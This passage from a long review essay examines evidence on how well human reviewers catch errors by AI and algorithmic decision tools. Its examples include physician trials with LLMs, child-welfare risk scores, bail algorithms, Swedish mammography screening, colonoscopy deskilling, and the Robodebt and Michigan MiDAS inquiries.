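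This distinction may not help when the decision is simply to approve or reject, because a reviewer cannot approve a false line to a greater or lesser degree. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier research disagrees on time pressure, with some experiments finding that it increases reliance on automation and others that it reduces it. Hurrying reviewers may still do harm where checking takes longer. Experts can estimate tumour cells by looking at one image, whereas a caseworker may have to replay a long recording.

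### A warning from other models

Most reviewers see only the output, with no sign of which cases deserve a closer look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to flag those cases. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating for each case, shown with a red, amber or green light, that averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

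Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. That is a worthwhile improvement, although the interval includes very small gains. Every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since physicians can't tell from a general accuracy figure whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

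The light may be less useful in ordinary work, where errors are less common. Suppose, hypothetically, that a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights correctly flag an error. That share falls to 14% if only 2% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers may learn to ignore the red lights. The light would also stay green for any mistake that all the models share. An office considering such a system would need to test it at the office's own error rate and on the kinds of cases its models tend to get wrong together.

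### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who already know the AI's answer may look mainly for evidence that it is right, a habit called confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated their confidence in each of the two possible answers. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online.

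The freelancers' research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have taken support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. The second caseworker in Mr Hale's case made a similar mistake when she treated the housing decision as confirmation. The freelancers ended up with 73% to 74% of the questions right, slightly below the model's 75%. Ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 other participants.

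Reviewers may catch more errors if they form their own view before seeing the AI's. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately, and decided more accurately, when they formed a hypothesis before seeing its recommendation. Recchia's freelancers and Rosbach's pathologists also gave their own view first. Their results show that this step is not enough, especially for people who know little about the subject, but not whether it helped, because everyone in those experiments followed the same order. A caseworker would have to write down the main facts of a visit before reading the draft, which would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

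Showing reviewers the case against an answer may be more practical. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, about four problems each. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate across all questions. The researchers had not planned the analysis of wrong answers, so it needs repeating. In Mr Hale's case, software could show reviewers the strongest evidence that his daughter does not live with him, the passage saying that she stayed in March after his operation.

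### Expertise and training

Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI advice and found nine that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on work that matched their own jobs. Three studies that did find automation bias also tested experts this way, and they reported a much weaker effect. Online workers often want to finish quickly, so their results may reflect their motivation more than their trust in AI.

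This pattern comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, not from giving experts and novices the same task. The pathology study supports it, since more experienced experts relied less on the AI. But expertise only reduces the problem, because even very experienced radiologists did much worse in the mammogram experiment when the suggestion was wrong.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI may also matter. Some of Beck's participants had answered questions about automation a week before the task. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment did not vary scepticism, so other differences between participants could explain these results. Reviewers selected for their distrust might also ignore good advice, as the hiring and lending professionals did.

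There is less evidence that training helps. All the physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT-4o trial had taken an AI course, so the trial could not measure the effect of training. Recchia and colleagues gave participants in their GPT-3.5 experiment tips on how to cross-examine the model, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer. The participants' final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's initial answer. Half of the 106 freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to research, which did not help. In the hiring and lending experiment, the warning about discrimination did not make professionals more suspicious either. These results give little support to the AI Act's assumption that awareness of automation bias will improve oversight.

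### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help a reviewer see why an output is wrong, but it could also make a wrong output more convincing. In some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, general information about how a system worked reduced excessive trust, while in others it added to the workload without improving decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that such information helps most when people cannot easily check a prediction against the source. Someone reading a text can check by looking for the relevant passage.

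Citations seem to give reviewers a way to check an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with an AI system called CORA. CORA displayed an answer and its sources, and the physicians rated whether the sources supported the answer before making their final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

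Those 23 are only 3% of all decisions, but in most decisions CORA could not have misled anyone. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician abandoned the right answer. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one citation supported CORA.

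The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of raters found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. Supportive citations also made physicians more likely to accept CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong. Citations are mainly a problem in the other 7% of questions with a supporting source, where the answer is wrong but appears to have evidence behind it. Ordinary accuracy figures would hide these errors because citations help in most cases.

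Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians judged the support themselves, so one whom CORA had already persuaded might have read its sources more generously. The numbers are also small, and the confidence interval for the eight in 23 runs from 17% to 53%. Still, the difference is large enough that an office should not assume reviewers will catch its errors just because each line has a link.

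### Paying for accuracy

Bonuses for accuracy have had disappointing results. Beck and colleagues offered an extra £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful effect. The people Recchia recruited later could earn $15 for each correct answer, but online research still made them more confident in wrong answers.

What an employer rewards may matter more than how much it pays. If 2% of notes are wrong, a reviewer who approves every note is 98% accurate, so a bonus for overall accuracy gives her little reason to search for errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, but target frequency had a stronger effect than reward. Paying reviewers for each error they find would encourage them to report errors that aren't there,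 unless someone checked their reports.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Catching errors is only useful if reviewers don't introduce too many of their own. Let p be the prevalence of errors, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If every error they catch ends up corrected and all errors matter equally, reviewing improves the records only when

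p × d > (1 − p) × f.

If 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong (p) and reviewers correct 60% of those errors (d), review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly change less than about 1.2% of the correct outputs (f). If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Reviewers who used to reduce errors can therefore start adding more than they remove, even if they are as accurate as before.

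*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants could adjust recommendations before these became decisions. Participants were least likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, and their adjustments made the final decisions worse overall. People were more willing to use an algorithm when they could intervene, so human oversight can increase confidence in a system while reducing its accuracy.

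Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a broader version of this pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together led to losses in decision-making tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

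AI systems have improved greatly since then, which makes the second situation more common. Later results fit the pattern. In Recchia's GPT-3.5 experiment, participants were about four points less accurate than the model. In the dermatology study, the published figures imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, whereas physicians using it were right in 82.6% of all decisions. The two sets of questions overlap but are not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

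A welfare office's position is somewhat different, because its caseworker attended the conversation that the AI summarised and may know things about Mr Hale that the recording does not contain. The meta-analysis suggests that her review is most likely to help on those points, and less so where she has no information beyond the recording.

### Which conditions have the best support

Ranked by the strength of the evidence, the conditions that help reviewers catch more errors are:

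1. **More frequent errors.** Several research groups have increased detection by making targets common or planting extra ones. The experiments used images and letters, and the benefit may not extend to unfamiliar errors.
2. **Easy objections.** Beck's large randomised experiment shows that people reject fewer wrong outputs when rejection takes extra work. Removing that work also produces more needless objections.
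3. **An independent warning.** One randomised trial with physicians supports this, but half of its cases contained errors and the size of the benefit is uncertain.
4. **Arguments against the output.** These helped when the model was wrong, according to an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.
5. **Enough time.** In the pathology study, more time made the wrongly overturned estimates less inaccurate but did not reduce their number.

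Reviewers might catch more errors if they form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, if they are chosen for expertise or scepticism, or if they are rewarded for finding rare errors. However, the evidence for these measures comes from comparisons between different people or from tasks unlike reviewing AI text. General bonuses and warnings about bias have so far shown little benefit. Citations help reviewers accept correct answers but may also make them accept wrong ones.

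## Studies of reviewers working with systems in use

Unlike the experiments, studies of systems in use involve real stakes and habits that reviewers have formed over months. In a child welfare office or a courtroom, someone can lose their family or their freedom because of a mistake.

But outside the laboratory, researchers often don't know the right answer. If a judge detains a defendant whom the software would have released, nobody finds out how that defendant would have behaved if released. Staff also choose which outputs to override, so the cases they override differ from the ones they accept. And when a person agrees with a score, they might have made the same decision without it. The most informative studies get round these problems by using differences that arose by chance, such as which judge heard a case or which score appeared on the screen.

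### Child welfare screeners and a software fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of the family's past contact with welfare, justice and health services. One statistical model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software displays a flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

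De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a fault in this system. For some families, the live database query returned zeros in place of real entries, so the software calculated a score as if part of their history did not exist. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records and could then compare them with the scores that screeners had seen.

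Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low but only around 30% of the others, so they were not simply following the screen. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

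Besides the tool's output, the screeners had the caller's account and access to the county's records system, which still held the correct history. Many had also learned the job before they had the tool. The tool gave them a number with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had displayed its inputs, the screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or might have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the records.

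This implies the screeners corrected for the fault without discovering it. They disagreed with particular scores for reasons of their own, which protected some families, but the software kept producing wrong scores. An institution that wants to fix its errors also needs someone to notice that the disagreements have a common cause.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners investigated 66% of all the families with a flag, but only 57% of those whose flag was a mistake, which looks like partial correction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a second paper by the same three researchers on the same data, counted only 41 mistaken flags. It found that screeners had investigated these families more often than similar families without a flag. Both findings can be true if the flag made screeners more likely to investigate and the other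 information partly offset its effect. The investigations that followed a mistaken flag also seemed less likely to lead to services. That hints at errors of commission, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

The errors were not random, either. A false zero changes a score only if the family has some history that should have been counted, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other data which scores would be wrong. The study therefore shows that screeners often reach a different decision when the contrary evidence is in a file they can open, much as the Dutch participants did when a written assessment contradicted the score beside it. It doesn't show that screeners can catch every kind of error.

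The screeners also reduced a racial gap that the tool would have widened. After the county began using the tool, screeners investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had selected the same number of families by score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%.

### Scores that staff barely use

Another child welfare office hardly used its score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score.

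The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their view, they said the algorithm relied too much on old history or lacked context. They may often have been right, but a team can raise these objections to any score it dislikes. However, even the highest score meant only a 35% chance that the authorities would remove the child within two years, so a team that kept to its view was not ignoring a clear warning.

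The difference between the two counties may come from the flag. In Allegheny County, the tool's clearest effect was on families whose correct score called for a flag. Screeners investigated 77% of them after the tool arrived, up from 65%. Screeners had to go to a supervisor to close a flagged report, whereas a Douglas County team could disagree with a score without that step. Similarly, *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when the courts added recommendations to the risk predictions, although the predictions stayed the same.

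### How often judges depart from risk scores

Many American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these tools and similar ones for sentencing and parole. They conclude that judges often override the tools' recommendations, that the tools have had modest effects at most, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much.

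The tools are not very accurate, which is one reason to override them. Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who went on to offend or abscond than to one who did not. Random scoring would get this right 50% of the time. For six American pretrial tools, the results ranged from 64% to 73%.

Judges may also ignore a tool for reasons that have more to do with the institution than with the score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool. The study attributes this to organisational factors, including changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool and differences between counties in their use of pre-sentence reports. Distrust of algorithms does not explain it, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

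The best evidence on whether a score improves decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). At a first hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail. Software made a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it only in cases selected at random.

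In the trial, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in about 70% when they did not, so seeing it seems to have changed only about one decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe judges as following the recommendation 70% of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred even if the judges had not seen it.

It did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could show this even though nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, fewer of them received cash bail by mistake in that group. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing that share.

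The trial also suggests that the software alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in a study of bail in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, rejecting about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

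To evaluate the overrides, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what the detained defendants would have done if released. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. From this they estimated how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Without the random assignment, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have been worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

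On average, the overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, so their characteristics are suggestive at most.

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another person had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

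Angelova's algorithm beat most judges, while the software in Dane County did worse than the judge. The results may differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judges ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the software's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still make many mistakes if its designers set the threshold for cash bail too low.

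### Overriding is not the same as correcting

In Angelova's data, the good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. An auditor therefore could not conclude from frequent overrides that a court's judges were checking the software carefully. To tell the good judges from the bad, the auditor would have to know how the overridden cases turned out.

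Judges also override recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia systematically departed from a risk assessment tool when sentencing, which suggests that they had other goals. For example, they were lenient towards young defendants even when their risk scores were high. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may fully accept the prediction. In that case, the override expresses a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing and does not correct an error.

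Other departures are harder to defend. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that when the software recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges more often refused alternatives to prison if the offender was Black. Elections can also affect how often judges follow the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to accept a recommendation to detain, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed throughout, so the shift brought no clear gain or loss in accuracy.

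### An arbitrary score in college admissions

Many decisions have no right answer to check them against, even in hindsight. A university can't establish that it should have admitted a particular applicant. Researchers can still examine whether an arbitrary change in a score alters the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) examined this at a selective American university.

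The researchers built two models that predicted admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. The same applicant could therefore get a 5 or a 7 depending only on how many years of decisions the model was trained on.

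Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow consistently with the size of the disagreement. Applicants with higher scores were still much more likely to be admitted. Officers evidently valued many of the same things that raised the models' scores, so a strong correlation between scores and decisions did not mean that the officers were following the scores.

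The result is less reassuring than it looks because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Across all 14,305 applicants, that would amount to about 140 places.

Lee and colleagues also note that the officers might have given the score little weight, or might have relied on it while ignoring small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and officers still read the essays and recommendation letters. A score presented as a recommendation to officers with less time could have more influence. The experiment shows that officers resisted arbitrary variation, but it doesn't show that they caught mistakes, because nobody knew which of the two scores was better.

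### Breast screening in Sweden

People and AI performed well together in a Swedish trial of breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which took part in the trial.

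*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. They had 44% fewer readings to do, and false positives did not increase significantly. The researchers had to wait to learn how many cancers the radiologists missed, because the number found doesn't show this.

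Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which they define as those that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). This 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse.

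These figures also give the sensitivity of screening, meaning the share of cancers that it found:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

This is 6.4 ÷ 7.95, or about 80%, with AI support and 5.0 ÷ 6.76, or about 74%, without it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the difference was statistically significant and that specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

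AI support added 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours that the radiologists found early, while others might never have harmed anyone. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, so the improvement needs careful interpretation. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

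Several features of the trial probably helped. The radiologists had a narrow task and looked at the original image every time, so no one had to approve a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The software also assigned the second reader to the images where cancers were most common. In Norwegian data, 87% of the cancers found at screening had received the top score from the software version used in MASAI. If a tenth of images get that score and six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, about five of those cancers will be among the 100 images that two people read, and about one will be among the other 900. The prevalence effect should therefore be weaker for the second reader than for a reviewer who checks everything.

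The same arrangement is weak for the 900 images that only one person reads. In the Norwegian data, 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10. Under the Swedish rule, only one person would have read those mammograms, after seeing a score that suggested cancer was unlikely.

The researchers could measure this kind of failure because follow-up let them count the missed cancers that later came to light, as they usually do. A false entry in a welfare file may never come to light unless the office looks for it.

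Studies of routine screening have found similar gains in detection, though without random assignment. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number of women for further tests. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

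These results measure how well the radiologists and the AI performed together, not how often the radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong. The combined performance could be good even if the radiologists rarely corrected the AI, as long as the AI was usually right or made different mistakes from theirs.

### Loss of skill

Someone who works with AI for months may lose some of the skill needed to catch its errors, as the model of declining human knowledge predicts. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video. After that, whether a doctor used it depended on the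 date of the examination.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

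A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of everything else that changed at the same time. Critics pointed to workload, which rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors in a hurry find fewer growths. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the records did not capture.

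The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Yet randomised trials, which *Augmentation or erosion?* counts among the strongest evidence for medical AI, have found that such software helps doctors. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or something else was reducing detection in both kinds of examination. The second seems more likely to me for at least part of the drop, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

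Even if the software caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to waiting for a highlighted box and searched less thoroughly without the software. That habit might be reversible. A trial could distinguish these possibilities by randomly giving the software to some centres, keeping workloads equal and retesting the doctors after a few weeks without AI.

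The study also can't show what happens to people who never worked without AI, since all its doctors trained before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same question about the call screeners, many of whom had learned to read raw records before they were given scores. If the screeners resisted the wrong scores because of that experience, the county's protection will weaken as they retire, even if no screener loses any skill.

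### Where field and laboratory results agree and conflict

In both field and laboratory studies, reviewers did not automatically follow a score. Bail judges rejected many recommendations, as did the hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and in both settings the rejections often made the results worse. Both kinds of study also suggest that small obstacles affect reviewers' decisions. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to type in a correction, and screeners investigated more families when closing a report required a supervisor's approval.

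The laboratory and field studies seem to conflict most over medical images. In the laboratory, wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists, yet in Sweden radiologists with AI support did at least as well as two radiologists without it. The laboratory figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong, whereas the Swedish figures cover every woman screened, and the AI was probably right about most of them. The Swedish radiologists may have been just as easy to mislead in the remaining cases. If so, the cancers they miss will tend to be those the AI misjudges, as the laboratory result predicts. The trial still shows that screening with AI support misses no more cancers than ordinary screening does.

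Findings differ more sharply on how reviewers' habits change over time. Short experiments raise the concern that reviewers who see few errors will gradually stop looking for them. The Polish doctors may have done something like this, but judges in Virginia used the risk scores less as the years passed. Perhaps the judges had their own view of each defendant and didn't need the score, while software that highlights growths takes over part of the doctors' search. Reviewers may therefore come to rely more on tools that do some of their work and less on tools that add an opinion.

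These findings apply only in part to AI that writes text. The call screeners, judges and admissions officers all received a number alongside a file that did not depend on it, so they could use the file to challenge the number. In Mr Hale's case the model wrote the file, so a reviewer could not use it as an independent check on the model.

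## What official inquiries found about errors that lasted

When a government harms many people, a commission, an auditor or a court sometimes investigates. These inquiries are slow, but their power to demand documents and question witnesses lets them trace an error from the computer's output to the decision and on to whoever noticed it. Official bodies have examined three automated benefit systems, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and a British police report that contained a false statement from a chatbot. Two further cases, a consultants' report with fabricated citations and a false tip that an AI model sent to the police, are known only from what the companies and officials have disclosed. The same five questions apply to all six cases: what the error was, what the human step consisted of, how many people it affected, how long it lasted and who ended it.

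### Robodebt and averaged incomes

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The government introduced it in 2015 as a budget measure and applied it to payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, a method that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found inaccurate and unlawful in its July 2023 report.

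The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13. She reports her earnings correctly, but her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. An expert who reported to the commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption fails for many people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

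The agency had used algorithms before Robodebt, as Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, but staff had generally investigated a mismatch before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the main human check was the person accused of owing the money, who had to show that the notice was wrong, sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The figures are compatible because the government did not collect every debt it raised.

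The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, although its faults were public knowledge for most of that time. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The tribunal that hears welfare appeals also rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could help the claimant who had appealed, but the agency kept using the method on everyone else.

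Other safeguards also failed. The commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a set of extracts on a law blog, notes that the final report made damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two watchdogs that might have intervened. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

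In the Australian case, signals that exposed the error came early and from several sources, contrary to premise 4 of the argument about self-correction, which is that such signals come late or never. Australia's arrangements for finding the error worked, but nothing obliged the agency to stop once the error was found.

### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that it operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

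The state's later reviews are unusually informative because they separated cases in which the computer alone had found fraud from cases with "some level of staff involvement". Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 computer-only cases, or 93%, were not fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 reviewers had re-examined 14,454 of the roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement and overturned 6,872, or 47.5% of those re-examined.

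These figures do not establish that staff halved the errors. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the cases they worked on may have had stronger evidence from the start. The figures also leave out any accusations that staff dropped, because the state reviewed only findings of fraud. They therefore measure the share of surviving accusations that were wrong and cannot show what share of wrong accusations staff caught.

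The published figures are consistent with staff catching most of the false accusations or very few of them, depending on how many were false to begin with. Suppose that 93 of every 100 accusations reaching staff were wrong, and staff kept all seven correct ones. If 47.5% of the accusations they kept were wrong, they let through about six false ones and stopped the other 87, a detection rate of 93%. If only 50 of every 100 were wrong, and staff again kept all the correct ones, they let through about 45 false ones and stopped five, a detection rate of about 10%.

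In 72% of the overturned staff cases, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year, and treated the average as proof that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits without reporting wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Without those cases, the share overturned falls from 47.5% to about 13%.

So most of the errors that remained despite the staff's involvement came from a rule the agency had approved. An employee who carefully checked such a case against the agency's rules would have confirmed the false accusation. The housing official who cut Mr Hale's rent support was in a similar position, except that he had the right rule and a wrong fact. Because reviewers catch errors by comparing cases with a standard, they can't be expected to catch a fault in the standard itself.

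The reversals also don't establish exactly how many people were innocent. The agency overturned a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have broken the rules. The reversals do establish that the state had not proved its case, which is reason enough to withdraw a fraud finding. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant. In 7.5%, the agency had received the relevant information after its original decision and kept it on file without changing the decision.

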